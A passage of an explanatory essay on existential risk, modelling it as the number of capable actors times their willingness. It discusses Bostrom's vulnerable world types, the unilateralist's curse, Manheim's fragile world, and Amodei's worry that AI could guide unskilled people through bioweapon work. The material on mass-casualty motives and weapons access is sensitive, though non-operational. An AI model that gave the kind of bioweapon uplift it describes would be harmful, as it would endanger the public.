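A factor could also matter more because its plausible range is wider. A and B are misleading here because hardly anybody expects humanity to become a species of peaceniks or of psychopaths. The plausible range of P also depends on whose P it is. A single leader's P could be anything from almost zero to almost one, so a change of leader could transform the risk. The average P of a million biologists could not get close to one unless a great many of them wanted to end civilization. But a much lower average would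 still be disastrous, since with a million capable people an average of one in a million means one expected trigger a year.

A factor's range is different from its share of our uncertainty. For nuclear war between the United States and Russia, observers know fairly well who could start it, so most of the uncertainty in E × P comes from P. Learning more about the leaders and their chains of command would improve the estimate much more than recounting the people in charge. For biotechnology, both E and P are very uncertain, and a single study of either might change the estimate a thousandfold.

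Historians are usually more interested in which factor has changed. By that standard technology matters more, because murderous people have long existed but the means of ending civilization are new. Future risk depends on how fast each factor changes. If E doubles every ten years, P has to halve every ten years to keep the annual risk constant. Sotos calculates that even 1 per cent annual growth in E, with P unchanged, reduces the median survival time from 600 years to about 190.

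People deciding how to spend money need to know the cost of changing each factor. Because E and P have the same elasticity, a small percentage cut in either reduces risk by about the same amount. If a million dollars could lower either E by 1 per cent or P by 2 per cent, spending it on P would remove about twice as much risk. This would be true even if E had the wider range, contributed more of the uncertainty and had caused all of the historical increase.

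### Whether agents have a share of the risk

None of these five meanings gives the percentage of total risk due to agents. There may be no such percentage, because agents and technologies do not produce separate amounts of risk that add up to the total.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) uses a brick wall to explain the problem. If two men both lay bricks, an observer can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and bricks. He was writing about attempts to say how much of a person's height or intelligence comes from genes and how much from the environment.

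Some questions about which of two causes matters more have answers. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, begins by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can calculate the gravitational force from one law and the electrical force from another, and compare them. No comparable laws give separate risks for motives and technology, because motives without any technology would produce no risk, and neither would a technology that nobody could ever set off, even by accident.

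A popular analogy compares such causes to the sides of a rectangle. *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles* (Tredoux, 2019) traces it to a 1958 textbook by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who wrote that asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence is like asking how much the width of a field contributes to its area. Hebb concluded that both causes were "of 100 per cent importance". The analogy fits E × P well because no part of a product belongs to one factor alone.

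The following table shows the problem with trying to divide up the risk. It gives the chance of catastrophe within a century for two values of E and two of P.

| | P = 1 in a billion | P = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| E = 2 | 0.00002% | 0.02% |
| E = 1 million | 9.5% | almost 100% |

In the world in the bottom right corner, catastrophe is almost certain. If its people had the lower P, the risk would be about 90 percentage points lower. If only two of them had access, it would be almost 100 points lower. These two contributions add up to about 190 points, nearly twice the total risk. The effect of P also depends on E. The same reduction in P lowers the risk by about 90 points when a million people have access, but by only 0.02 points when two do.

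In *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, the philosopher Northcott (2012) argues that such totals are not contradictory. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference between what happened and what would have happened under some stated alternative, with everything else held constant. Several causes can each have a large strength, so they don't have to share a fixed amount of credit. He assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone at Waterloo. Each army therefore made the whole difference between victory and defeat, even if the British had ten times as many soldiers. By the same reasoning, if a catastrophe needed both a new weapon and a fanatic willing to use it, each would get full credit.

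Researchers often try to avoid the problem by using analysis of variance, a statistical method that estimates how much of the difference between cases comes from differences in each factor. Lewontin objects that the result describes only the population studied. For example, if everybody in a population has the same genes, none of the variation in height is genetic, however strongly genes affect height. Similarly, if a forecaster compared only worlds with two capable actors, all of the variation in risk would come from P and none from technology.

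Lewontin also warns that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation, as happens in the table above. If the four worlds are equally likely, the variance of the risk is about 0.18. If E is always a million, the variance rises to about 0.20, because the two worlds with only two capable actors, both very safe, are gone and the remaining two have very different levels of risk.

The calculation is more complicated when the factors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives the example of plants whose genes make them grow large and also lead them to nutrient-rich soil. Genes and soil then jointly produce some of the variation in size, and a correct calculation needs a separate term for that part. E and P would also need one if, say, the worlds with the widest access also tended to have the most dangerous people.

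Tredoux replies to the rectangle analogy that two causes can be equally essential without being equally important. In a collection of rectangles with the same width but different heights, the differences in height explain all of the differences in area. He also points out that the logarithm of a rectangle's area is the sum of the logarithms of its sides. He further claims that even in a single 3-by-4 rectangle, the longer side contributes more to the area. This last claim cannot help compare E and P, because a rectangle's sides are both lengths, while E is a number of actors and P is a chance per year. Asking which is larger makes no sense, and measuring P per decade would make it about ten times larger.

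His point about logarithms is more useful. The logarithm of λ, the expected number of triggers, is the sum of the logarithms of E, P and the number of years. A tenfold increase in either E or P therefore multiplies λ by ten, whatever the value of the other. Lewontin himself accepts that analysis of variance can measure real causal relationships when effects add up in this way. Its results still depend on the range of values considered, but one can state that range.

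Suppose a forecaster thinks E will be between two and a million and P between one in a billion and one in a million, with both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and independent of each other. E then ranges over about 5.7 powers of ten and P over three. Because the variance of an even spread is proportional to the square of its width, E accounts for about 78 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of λ. If the forecaster instead thought P could be anywhere between one in a trillion and one in 10,000, P would range over eight powers of ten and account for about 66 per cent of the variance. These percentages are shares of the forecaster's uncertainty about λ, and they do not measure how much risk a given policy would remove.

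Statisticians are still working on the related problem of how to divide responsibility for an event that has already happened. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for two factors that are each either present or absent. Existential risk is a harder case, because the catastrophe has not happened and both E and P can take a huge range of values. A forecaster can still compare E and P by specifying which values of each are under consideration. Two forecasters who get different shares from the same formula must then disagree about how many people could get hold of such a weapon, how dangerous those people would be, or whether the two are correlated.

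## When catastrophe needs a destructive motive and when it does not

P combines terrorism, rivalry, greed and accidents, so two technologies could have the same E × P even if one is dangerous only when somebody wants mass death and the other is dangerous when ordinary people use it. A campaign against extremism might reduce the risk from the first technology but not from the second.

Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known attempt to separate catastrophes that need a destructive motive from those that do not. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do some harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball,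 which Bostrom attributes to luck.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. No institution can reliably get countries to cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And many actors have a wide, recognizably human range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

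Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He describes four types of vulnerability, which differ greatly in what motives people must have for disaster to follow.

### A few people with extreme motives

Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of material that is difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to build one with household materials. He thinks no government could have kept this secret for long, because any inventive science student would eventually have worked it out. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities. He calls this scenario "easy nukes", an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will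 almost certainly devastate civilization with it.

A weapon can create a Type-1 vulnerability without being both extremely easy to use and extremely destructive. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he would expect civilization to end within a few years. He calls this case "moderately easy bio-doom".

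Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every million people able to carry out an attack would do so once.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion | Capable people needed to expect that many attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
| 10 million | 120 | 120 million |
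| 100 million | 12 | 12 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 million |

Hundreds of people with separate grudges could destroy hundreds of cities without cooperating or even knowing about each other. The table leaves out famine, the crackdown that would follow the first attacks, and imitation. Bostrom expects imitation to be important because after one such attack everyone would know it was possible.

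The one-in-a-million figure probably doesn't fit every row, because the motive needed depends on the weapon. Someone might destroy a city for revenge or ransom without wanting civilization to end. Far fewer people would release a pathogen that kills billions, because they would have to accept those deaths. If only one capable person in 100 million would use the most destructive weapon, 100 million people would have to be capable of using it before one attack was likely.

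Bostrom defines the apocalyptic residual by what people would do, not by what they hope to achieve, so it can include an extortionist with a nuclear bomb as well as an attacker whose aim is destruction. It is therefore a much wider category than omnicidal agents, who would kill every human being if they could. The size of the residual is an empirical question, and Bostrom thinks that halving it would reduce Type-1 risk by much less than half.

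Ordinary hatred and greed could be enough for easy nukes to cause an existential catastrophe that none of the attackers wanted. In Bostrom's more pessimistic version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make a bomb any more. The survivors still know how to make bombs, so they do so again as soon as they have rebuilt enough industry. If this kept happening, humanity might never recover, which would be a stagnation risk in Torres's sense.

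### States that want to survive

A Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so, does not require anyone to have unusual values. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a version of the Cold War in which the side that attacked first would have survived almost unharmed.

By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate even after a surprise attack, partly because neither expected to find all of the other's missile submarines. Many nuclear strategists believe this made both sides less likely to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The real world may have been close to this one. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the United States had at one time known exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

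The ability to destroy all of a rival's weapons in a first strike could lead to a war that neither government wants. Suppose a government rates the damage from being attacked first at 100. If its rival could retaliate, the damage from striking first might be 95. If a first strike would destroy all of the rival's weapons, the damage might be only 5, from fallout and economic disruption. A government that wants only to limit its own losses should strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack by its rival is above 95 per cent in the first case, but above only 5 per cent in the second. The rival can do the same calculation, so each government may strike because it fears that the other is about to.

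Goodwill between the two countries could help. If the government also counted the deaths of its rival's citizens as a loss of 50, it would strike only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 55 per cent. Bostrom points out that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two countries felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But goodwill does little to reduce the other side's fear if that side cannot see it.

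Safe first strike is another case in which technology affects P. A new method of tracking submarines could raise it sharply even if the leaders and their values stayed the same. Bostrom notes that a few states able to start a nuclear war would not be very worrying if only one in a million governments in their position would do so. They become worrying when a technology gives normal governments a strong reason to attack.

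### Small benefits for billions of people

In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor has the power to devastate civilization. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. The damage comes from billions of people driving cars, heating their homes and cutting down trees. Sotos's model does not account for such a disaster, because E, the number of actors who could each devastate civilization, is zero.

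Bostrom suggests that slight selfishness may be enough to cause a catastrophe. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity, given how little most people donate to global charity. He adds that people may give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

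In this example, four billion people together cause 1.2 billion deaths, so each is responsible on average for about a third of a death, in return for less than 1 per cent of a year's income. Hardly anyone would accept that exchange if they had to meet the victim, but they might if the victims were strangers in the future and refusing would make no visible difference because everybody else would carry on.

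Even very unselfish people could cause this kind of disaster if they learned of the harm too late. Bostrom imagines greenhouse gases building up for a long time with hardly any noticeable effect before temperatures suddenly shoot up. During the buildup, curiosity about the atmosphere might help people discover the danger, but kindness would not.

### Disasters that nobody chose

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. But in 1954 American scientists miscalculated the yield of another test, Castle Bravo. They expected about 6 megatons, and at most 8, but the explosion reached 15 and poisoned people on islands downwind. Bostrom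 thinks humanity was lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the earlier one.

Bostrom classifies a technology as a Type-0 vulnerability if it carries a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default result of discovering it. This can happen even if the people responsible checked the technology as carefully as people normally do. Type-0 can be seen as the extreme case of Type-1, with the number of ill-intentioned people needed reduced to zero.

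Bostrom does not count an accident as Type-0 if rivalry pushed people into taking the risk. Suppose the calculations had given a 1 per cent chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and physicists needed ten more years to be sure. The American leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the test had then killed everyone, it would have been an accident, but Bostrom would classify it as Type-2a. His test is whether the actors would still have gone ahead if they could have coordinated. He thinks the same thing could happen in a race to build a superintelligent machine, if a developer launched an unsafe system because it expected a less careful rival to launch one otherwise.

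Bostrom's clearer example of Type-0 is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, so if it did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in their analysis. Values still have some influence, since the officials who fund such experiments may, as Bostrom observes, care more about scientific curiosity or national prestige, and less about safety, than the public does. But this kind of catastrophe doesn't require anyone to be malicious or even unusually reckless.

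### Accidents with known weapons

Other accidents could involve a known danger, as in Torres's example of 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of accidentally pressing a doomsday button. The chance that none of them presses it in a decade is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe within the decade is about 99.3 per cent. The median time to catastrophe would be about 17 months.

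The risk in Torres's example depends only on the number of buttons and the error rate, so it would be the same in a world of a thousand people as in Torres's world of 10 billion. Torres mentions that the 500 are only 0.000005 per cent of the larger population, which makes the outcome seem more surprising but doesn't affect the risk.

The assumed error rate of 1 per cent per decade is not based on any study of real accidents. Even that rate means only about one mistake per person every thousand years, but to bring the total risk down to 1 per cent per decade, each person's error rate would have to be about 500 times lower. For deliberate attacks to add as many expected triggers as accidents do, one in every hundred button-holders would have to press the button on purpose each decade.

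Making these 500 people kinder would probably not lower the error rate much, because even a completely selfish person has good reason to be careful with a button that would kill them too. Kindness could help indirectly if the 500 agreed to give up their buttons, but they would have to give up nearly all of them. With five left, the risk would still be about 5 per cent per decade.

Better design could reduce the risk more. Suppose the 500 worked in pairs, and each button worked only if both members of a pair pressed it. The chance that both would err in the same decade, even years apart, would be 1 in 10,000, and the total risk from all 250 pairs would be about 2.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a false alarm that fooled one member of a pair might well fool the other.

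Torres's buttons do not fit neatly into any of Bostrom's types. Their danger is known, unlike the hidden danger in Type-0, and they can cause a catastrophe without a member of the apocalyptic residual pressing one. The nearest match is Type-2a, if people keep the buttons because they benefit from having them while everyone else shares the risk. Nuclear powers that keep missiles ready to launch are in a similar position.

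### Well-meaning people who disagree

Some disasters could result from a deliberate choice by someone trying to do good. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five laboratories have made the same discovery, and each is considering whether to publish it. Publication would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on some scale, but nobody knows this. The laboratories estimate its value at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.3 and +0.2. Their average, −0.9, is close to the true value, and four of the five would keep the discovery secret, but the fifth publishes it because its estimate is positive.

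Bostrom and colleagues model each estimate as the true value plus a random error that is equally likely to raise or lower it. The next table applies their formula to errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It gives the harm in standard deviations, a measure of the errors' typical size.

| True harm | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
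| 2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |

The chance that at least one well-meaning agent goes ahead with a harmful action rises quickly with the number of agents, but falls quickly as the harm grows relative to the errors in their estimates of it. Hardly any well-meaning person would do something that was obviously likely to end civilization. The unilateralist's curse is more relevant to existential risk when the catastrophe is an unlikely side effect that people can reasonably disagree about, such as the misuse of published research.

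People have acted alone in this way. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and the animals became the country's most hated pest. In the late 1970s, four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and all had chosen to keep it secret. *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the secret because its staff thought that nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War.

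Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. Agents can share their evidence and reasoning, though this is risky when the information itself is dangerous, and they may still disagree afterwards. They can demand stronger evidence before acting, because anyone who is alone in favour is probably too optimistic. Or they can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote.

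For a harm of 1, these remedies would greatly reduce the chance of publication. If each of the five laboratories published only when its estimate was above 1 instead of above zero, the chance would fall from 58 per cent to 11 per cent. A majority vote would instead reduce it to about 3 per cent. If publication were actually good, with a true value of +1, the higher threshold would still leave a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five would publish.

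The same problem exists in reverse when any one agent can block an action. A treaty that needs every country's signature can fail because of the most pessimistic government, even if every government means well. A rule that lets anyone stop a dangerous project could therefore also let anyone stop a protective one.

The practical importance of the unilateralist's curse is disputed. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often contain the damage. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and tail risks (small chances of an extremely bad outcome). One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged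 it, the researchers relied on ordinary safety reviews that nobody had designed for a possible global disaster, often conducted by people with priorities similar to their own.

A stronger objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues admit that dissidents and whistleblowers are responsible for much of what people now regard as progress, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, cites this admission against their argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that past societies were so hostile to independent thought that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance.

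The historical record is a poor guide to existential risk because it contains only initiatives that humanity survived, and many of the failures could be corrected or at least contained. A policy of letting people try things can work very well for a long time and still be a bad one if a single failure would be final. That is a reason to apply the remedies to the few kinds of decision that could lead to such a failure, rather than to science or politics in general.

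Everyone in the model already wants what is best for the world, so better motives would not solve the problem. A willingness to give other people's judgement some weight would help. This willingness is also a disposition, but a very kind person can lack it.

### Is invention like drawing from an urn?

Several critics think the urn is a bad picture of how technology develops. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that it makes invention look random. He would prefer to look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. Researchers would do this by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He answers the complaint that this would be far too complicated by comparing it to a car, which also seems hopelessly complicated to its owner, although a good mechanic needs only a rough idea of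 what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail.

Bostrom had already conceded part of this. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which hint at their colour, and that strings connect some of them, so pulling one out drags others along. He also recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be impossible if nobody could tell them apart in advance.

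It is less clear that anyone could make a good map, or that it would be safe. Nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own invention, whereas a mechanic has seen thousands of cars break down. Ćirković points out that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, such as flying from New York to Paris. This shows that a map might be possible, but also that experts are bad at predicting new technologies, which the mapmakers would have to do. Nielsen (2023) gives another example in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. William Leahy, an American admiral with long experience of naval weapons, said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

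A map of black balls would also help anyone who wanted to find one. Nielsen describes a nuclear weapons designer who told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to explain it. Another physicist read the interview and worked out a design. A warning can also increase the danger when no reader is malicious. Leo Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and was so worried by it that he and Albert Einstein later wrote to President Roosevelt. Because of the rivalry with Germany, the government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could.

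Nielsen instead objects that a technology's danger depends on everything around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to suspect that one is possible. But once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that burned across the planet. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

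Whether it would take a destructive motive to burn this planet depends on how its inhabitants learned of the danger. If a chemist started the first fire by accident, the disaster would be Type-0. If chemists understood the danger before any fire started and the knowledge spread, it would be Type-1, and the planet would survive until somebody wanted to burn it.

Nielsen's point about surroundings applies to people as well. Bostrom's definition of a vulnerable world includes the semi-anarchic default condition, and one of that condition's three features is the range of human motives. The definition therefore covers both technology and people. Easy nukes, for example, might be a grey ball in a world of Torres's peaceniks. The urn metaphor leaves out the people, because a ball is black before anybody touches it, which makes the danger seem to belong entirely to the technology.

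Nielsen also doubts that the vulnerable world hypothesis can be tested in the usual way. Even if somebody invented a cheap technology that wiped out humanity, this would not prove that the outcome had been almost inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to develop capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable. He thinks many people assume this without arguing for it. That criticism is fair, but it does not make the vulnerable world hypothesis any more likely.

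In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that civilization could collapse without drawing a black ball. He replaces Bostrom's urn with a robot exploring a dangerous landscape in search of rewards. The robot might fall into a trap, which is Bostrom's worry, but it might also dig so much that the ground gives way. Manheim worries that useful technologies come to depend on one another until a failure in one place spreads everywhere. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could often borrow what it lacked from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and one failure could affect thousands of farms at once.

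His basic formula has the same form as the one for Torres's buttons. If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. If every part had an independent backup with the same failure rate, the chance would be only about 1 per cent. But backups cost money, so companies with the ordinary motive of saving money tend to leave them out.

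Manheim says his hypothesis would be false if any of three assumptions were wrong. At least one critical system, such as farming or communication, must keep becoming more efficient at the expense of resilience. Economic growth must not make resources so abundant that backups are easy to afford. And some weaknesses must remain hard to find. The first assumption is open to doubt, because people usually start paying for resilience after something has failed, and Manheim notes that engineers have deliberately made computer networks robust. A collapse might also be temporary, which would make it a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe. His argument is still a useful addition to Bostrom's, because it describes a risk that would exist even if nobody invented a doomsday weapon.

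### Which dispositions matter in each case

The table gives the disposition that contributes most to each kind of disaster, and the danger that would remain if that disposition disappeared.

| Case | Who causes it | Disposition that matters most | Danger that would remain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Many separate attackers | Malice | Accidents and reckless curiosity |
| Type-1, "moderately easy bio-doom" | One small group | Malice of a much rarer kind | Accidental release |
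| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | One or two states | Rivalry, mostly from fear | Launches by mistake |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Billions of people | Ordinary selfishness | Harm that nobody notices in time |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | One research team | None | All of it, though unusual caution might help |
| Torres's doomsday buttons | Any one of 500 people | Carelessness | Faulty equipment and deliberate use |
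| Unilateralist's curse | The most optimistic of several well-meaning agents | None of these, but too much trust in one's own judgement | Mistakes that the whole group shares |
| Manheim's fragile world | Many companies and governments | Mild selfishness, as a wish to save money | Weaknesses that nobody has found |

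## Whether those able to cause a catastrophe are those who want to

A deliberate catastrophe requires at least one person who is both able and willing to cause it. The number of such people cannot be calculated from separate counts of the able and the willing, because people who are able to cause a catastrophe may be more or less willing to do so than other people.

Suppose each of N people is either able or unable to cause a catastrophe, and either willing or unwilling. Mean ability is the share of people who are able, and mean intent is the share who are willing. Then

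number with both = N × (mean ability × mean intent + covariance).

The covariance between ability and willingness is zero if willingness is as common among those able to cause a catastrophe as in the whole population. It is positive if willingness is more common among them, and negative if it is less common.

If 1 per cent of a million people have the skill to make a certain weapon and 1 in 10,000 would use it, then 10,000 people are skilled and 100 are willing. The table shows how many people are both, on average, and what happens if an invention makes the skill unnecessary, so that all 100 willing people can use the weapon.

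| Willingness among the skilled | Skilled and willing | Increase if skill stops being needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times rarer than in the population | 0.1 | 1,000-fold |
| The same as in the population | 1 | 100-fold |
| Ten times more common | 10 | 10-fold |
| All 100 willing people are skilled | 100 | None |

In the top row, the invention raises E, the number of capable actors, a hundredfold. It also makes the average capable person ten times as likely to be willing to cause a catastrophe (P). Nobody's motives have changed, but the newcomers are more likely to be willing than the people who already had the skill. A forecaster who treated P as a fixed fact about human nature would underestimate the new danger by a factor of ten.

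Much of this increase can come early. Suppose the invention only widens the skilled group from 1 per cent of the population to 10 per cent, and the willing people outside the original group are spread evenly. This tenfold rise in E then increases the number of people who are both skilled and willing about ninetyfold, from 0.1 to about 9.

It would be very hard to find out which row describes the real world. The correlation coefficient in the top row is only about −0.0009, which most researchers would report as no correlation. Even if a perfect survey of all million people found nobody who was both skilled and willing, that would prove little, because there would be a 37 per cent chance of the same result if skill and willingness were unrelated.

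### Skilled people and destructive motives

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put new kinds of abuse "widely within reach of individuals or small groups", because these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require large facilities or rare materials. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and added a claim about what kind of people now have the ability to do such harm.

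Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a PhD, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Few such people want to kill strangers on a huge scale. A disturbed loner might want to but lacks the skill. Amodei worries that an AI system could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months, as technical support does with a computer problem, and so "break the correlation between ability and motive". In the example above, this would raise the number of dangerous people from 0.1 to 100.

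Amodei's description of the typical biologist is plausible, but he supports it with a few famous exceptions and no data on everyone else. One exception is the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Another is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. One member, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, and the cult tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola.

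Aum is evidence against the idea that a scientific education keeps people from committing mass murder. It also shows that a trained virologist with an organization behind him may still be unable to make a working biological weapon, so counting people with the right degree would overstate E.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are the best-known case of a scientist apparently using his own field of research to attack people. Amodei writes that the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins "seems to have orchestrated" them, and is right to be cautious because Ivins died before any trial. Swiss life scientists who took part in the project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* pointed out that the letters were the only large case of research-related misuse so far, although many of the tools had been available for years.

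A single attack gives only a very rough estimate of how often skilled people attack. If 180,000 people, Sotos's count of regular authors on genetic techniques, had had relevant skills for 20 years, the rate would be about one attack per 3.6 million person-years. The true rate could plausibly be five times higher or forty times lower, and the attack, which was carried out by letter, came nowhere near ending civilization. No comparable rate exists for unskilled people, who have never had the chance to try. The record suggests that skilled people rarely attack, but it does not establish that they are more restrained than everyone else would be with the same skills.

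Some research on terrorism points towards a positive correlation between the ability to cause a catastrophe and the desire to. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineers are heavily overrepresented among violent Islamist extremists. An engineering degree is not much use for making a pathogen, and someone who would bomb an embassy may not want to end civilization. But the finding makes it harder to assume that technical education and good career prospects keep people away from violence.

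Amodei accepts that many terrorists are fairly well educated and thinks this is compatible with a negative correlation. If an attack requires great skill, everyone who succeeds will be skilled, even if skilled people rarely try. In the top row of the table, for instance, every successful attacker would come from the skilled 1 per cent, although a skilled person is ten times less likely than average to be willing. Amodei adds that less able people do commit mass killings that need little ability, such as school shootings. This answer works well for attacks like the anthrax letters but less well for Gambetta and Hertog's engineers, unless violent groups preferred recruits with technical skill, because joining such a group does not require any.

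People can also acquire an ability because of what they want to do with it. A determined attacker might study for years, apply for a job in the right laboratory or recruit an expert. Removing the need for skill would make less difference to such an attacker than to an impulsive one who would never have finished the training.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that people who could use a biological weapon might not bother. The weapon could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed individuals might also lack the patience for months of careful work. He notes that mass murderers tend to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, though no change in technology explains the shift.

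If he is right about the copying, not everyone willing to kill many people would be willing to use this weapon, and the 100 willing people in the example might be only one or two. But Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since fashions change and ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, are often patient. He thinks an attack probably would not come as soon as one became widely possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over several years and millions of people.

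Access controls can reduce the overlap between the able and the willing without making skilled people much rarer. If the employers of the 10,000 skilled people could identify half of the willing ones and keep them out of laboratories, the expected number of dangerous people would halve, while almost everyone else kept working. AI companies try something similar by training their models to refuse help with weapons and adding software that blocks dangerous answers. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that insiders can get around checks on identity and authorization. Insiders already have the ability, so protection depends on colleagues and employers noticing a change in motive.

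### How many people have to agree

Some attacks would take more than one person. If an attack needs k willing people, and each is independently willing with probability p, the chance that a given team will go ahead is p^k. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is 1 in 100 million for a pair and 1 in a trillion for a team of three. If the million people in the example worked in randomly chosen teams of three, the chance that at least one team had three willing members would be about 1 in 3 million.

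But terrorists do not choose their colleagues at random. If all 100 willing people could find one another, they could form 33 teams of three, 100 million times as many as random mixing would produce. p^k is therefore badly misleading for a group like Aum, whose members had joined the same organization and shared its beliefs, and whose leaders could look for recruits with useful training.

Recruiting accomplices risks exposure. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 1 per cent chance of joining and a 1 per cent chance of going to the police. The plotter then has an even chance of finding one accomplice before being reported, a 25 per cent chance of finding two, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding ten. If people were nine times as likely to report the plot as to join it, the chance of finding even two would be 1 per cent. A plot that needs many accomplices can therefore fail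 even when plenty of people in the population are willing to join.

Only people who understand the purpose count towards k. A supplier who sells ordinary equipment, or a technician who believes he is working on a vaccine, does not have to share the plotters' aims. A large programme might employ thousands of people while telling only a few dozen what it was for.

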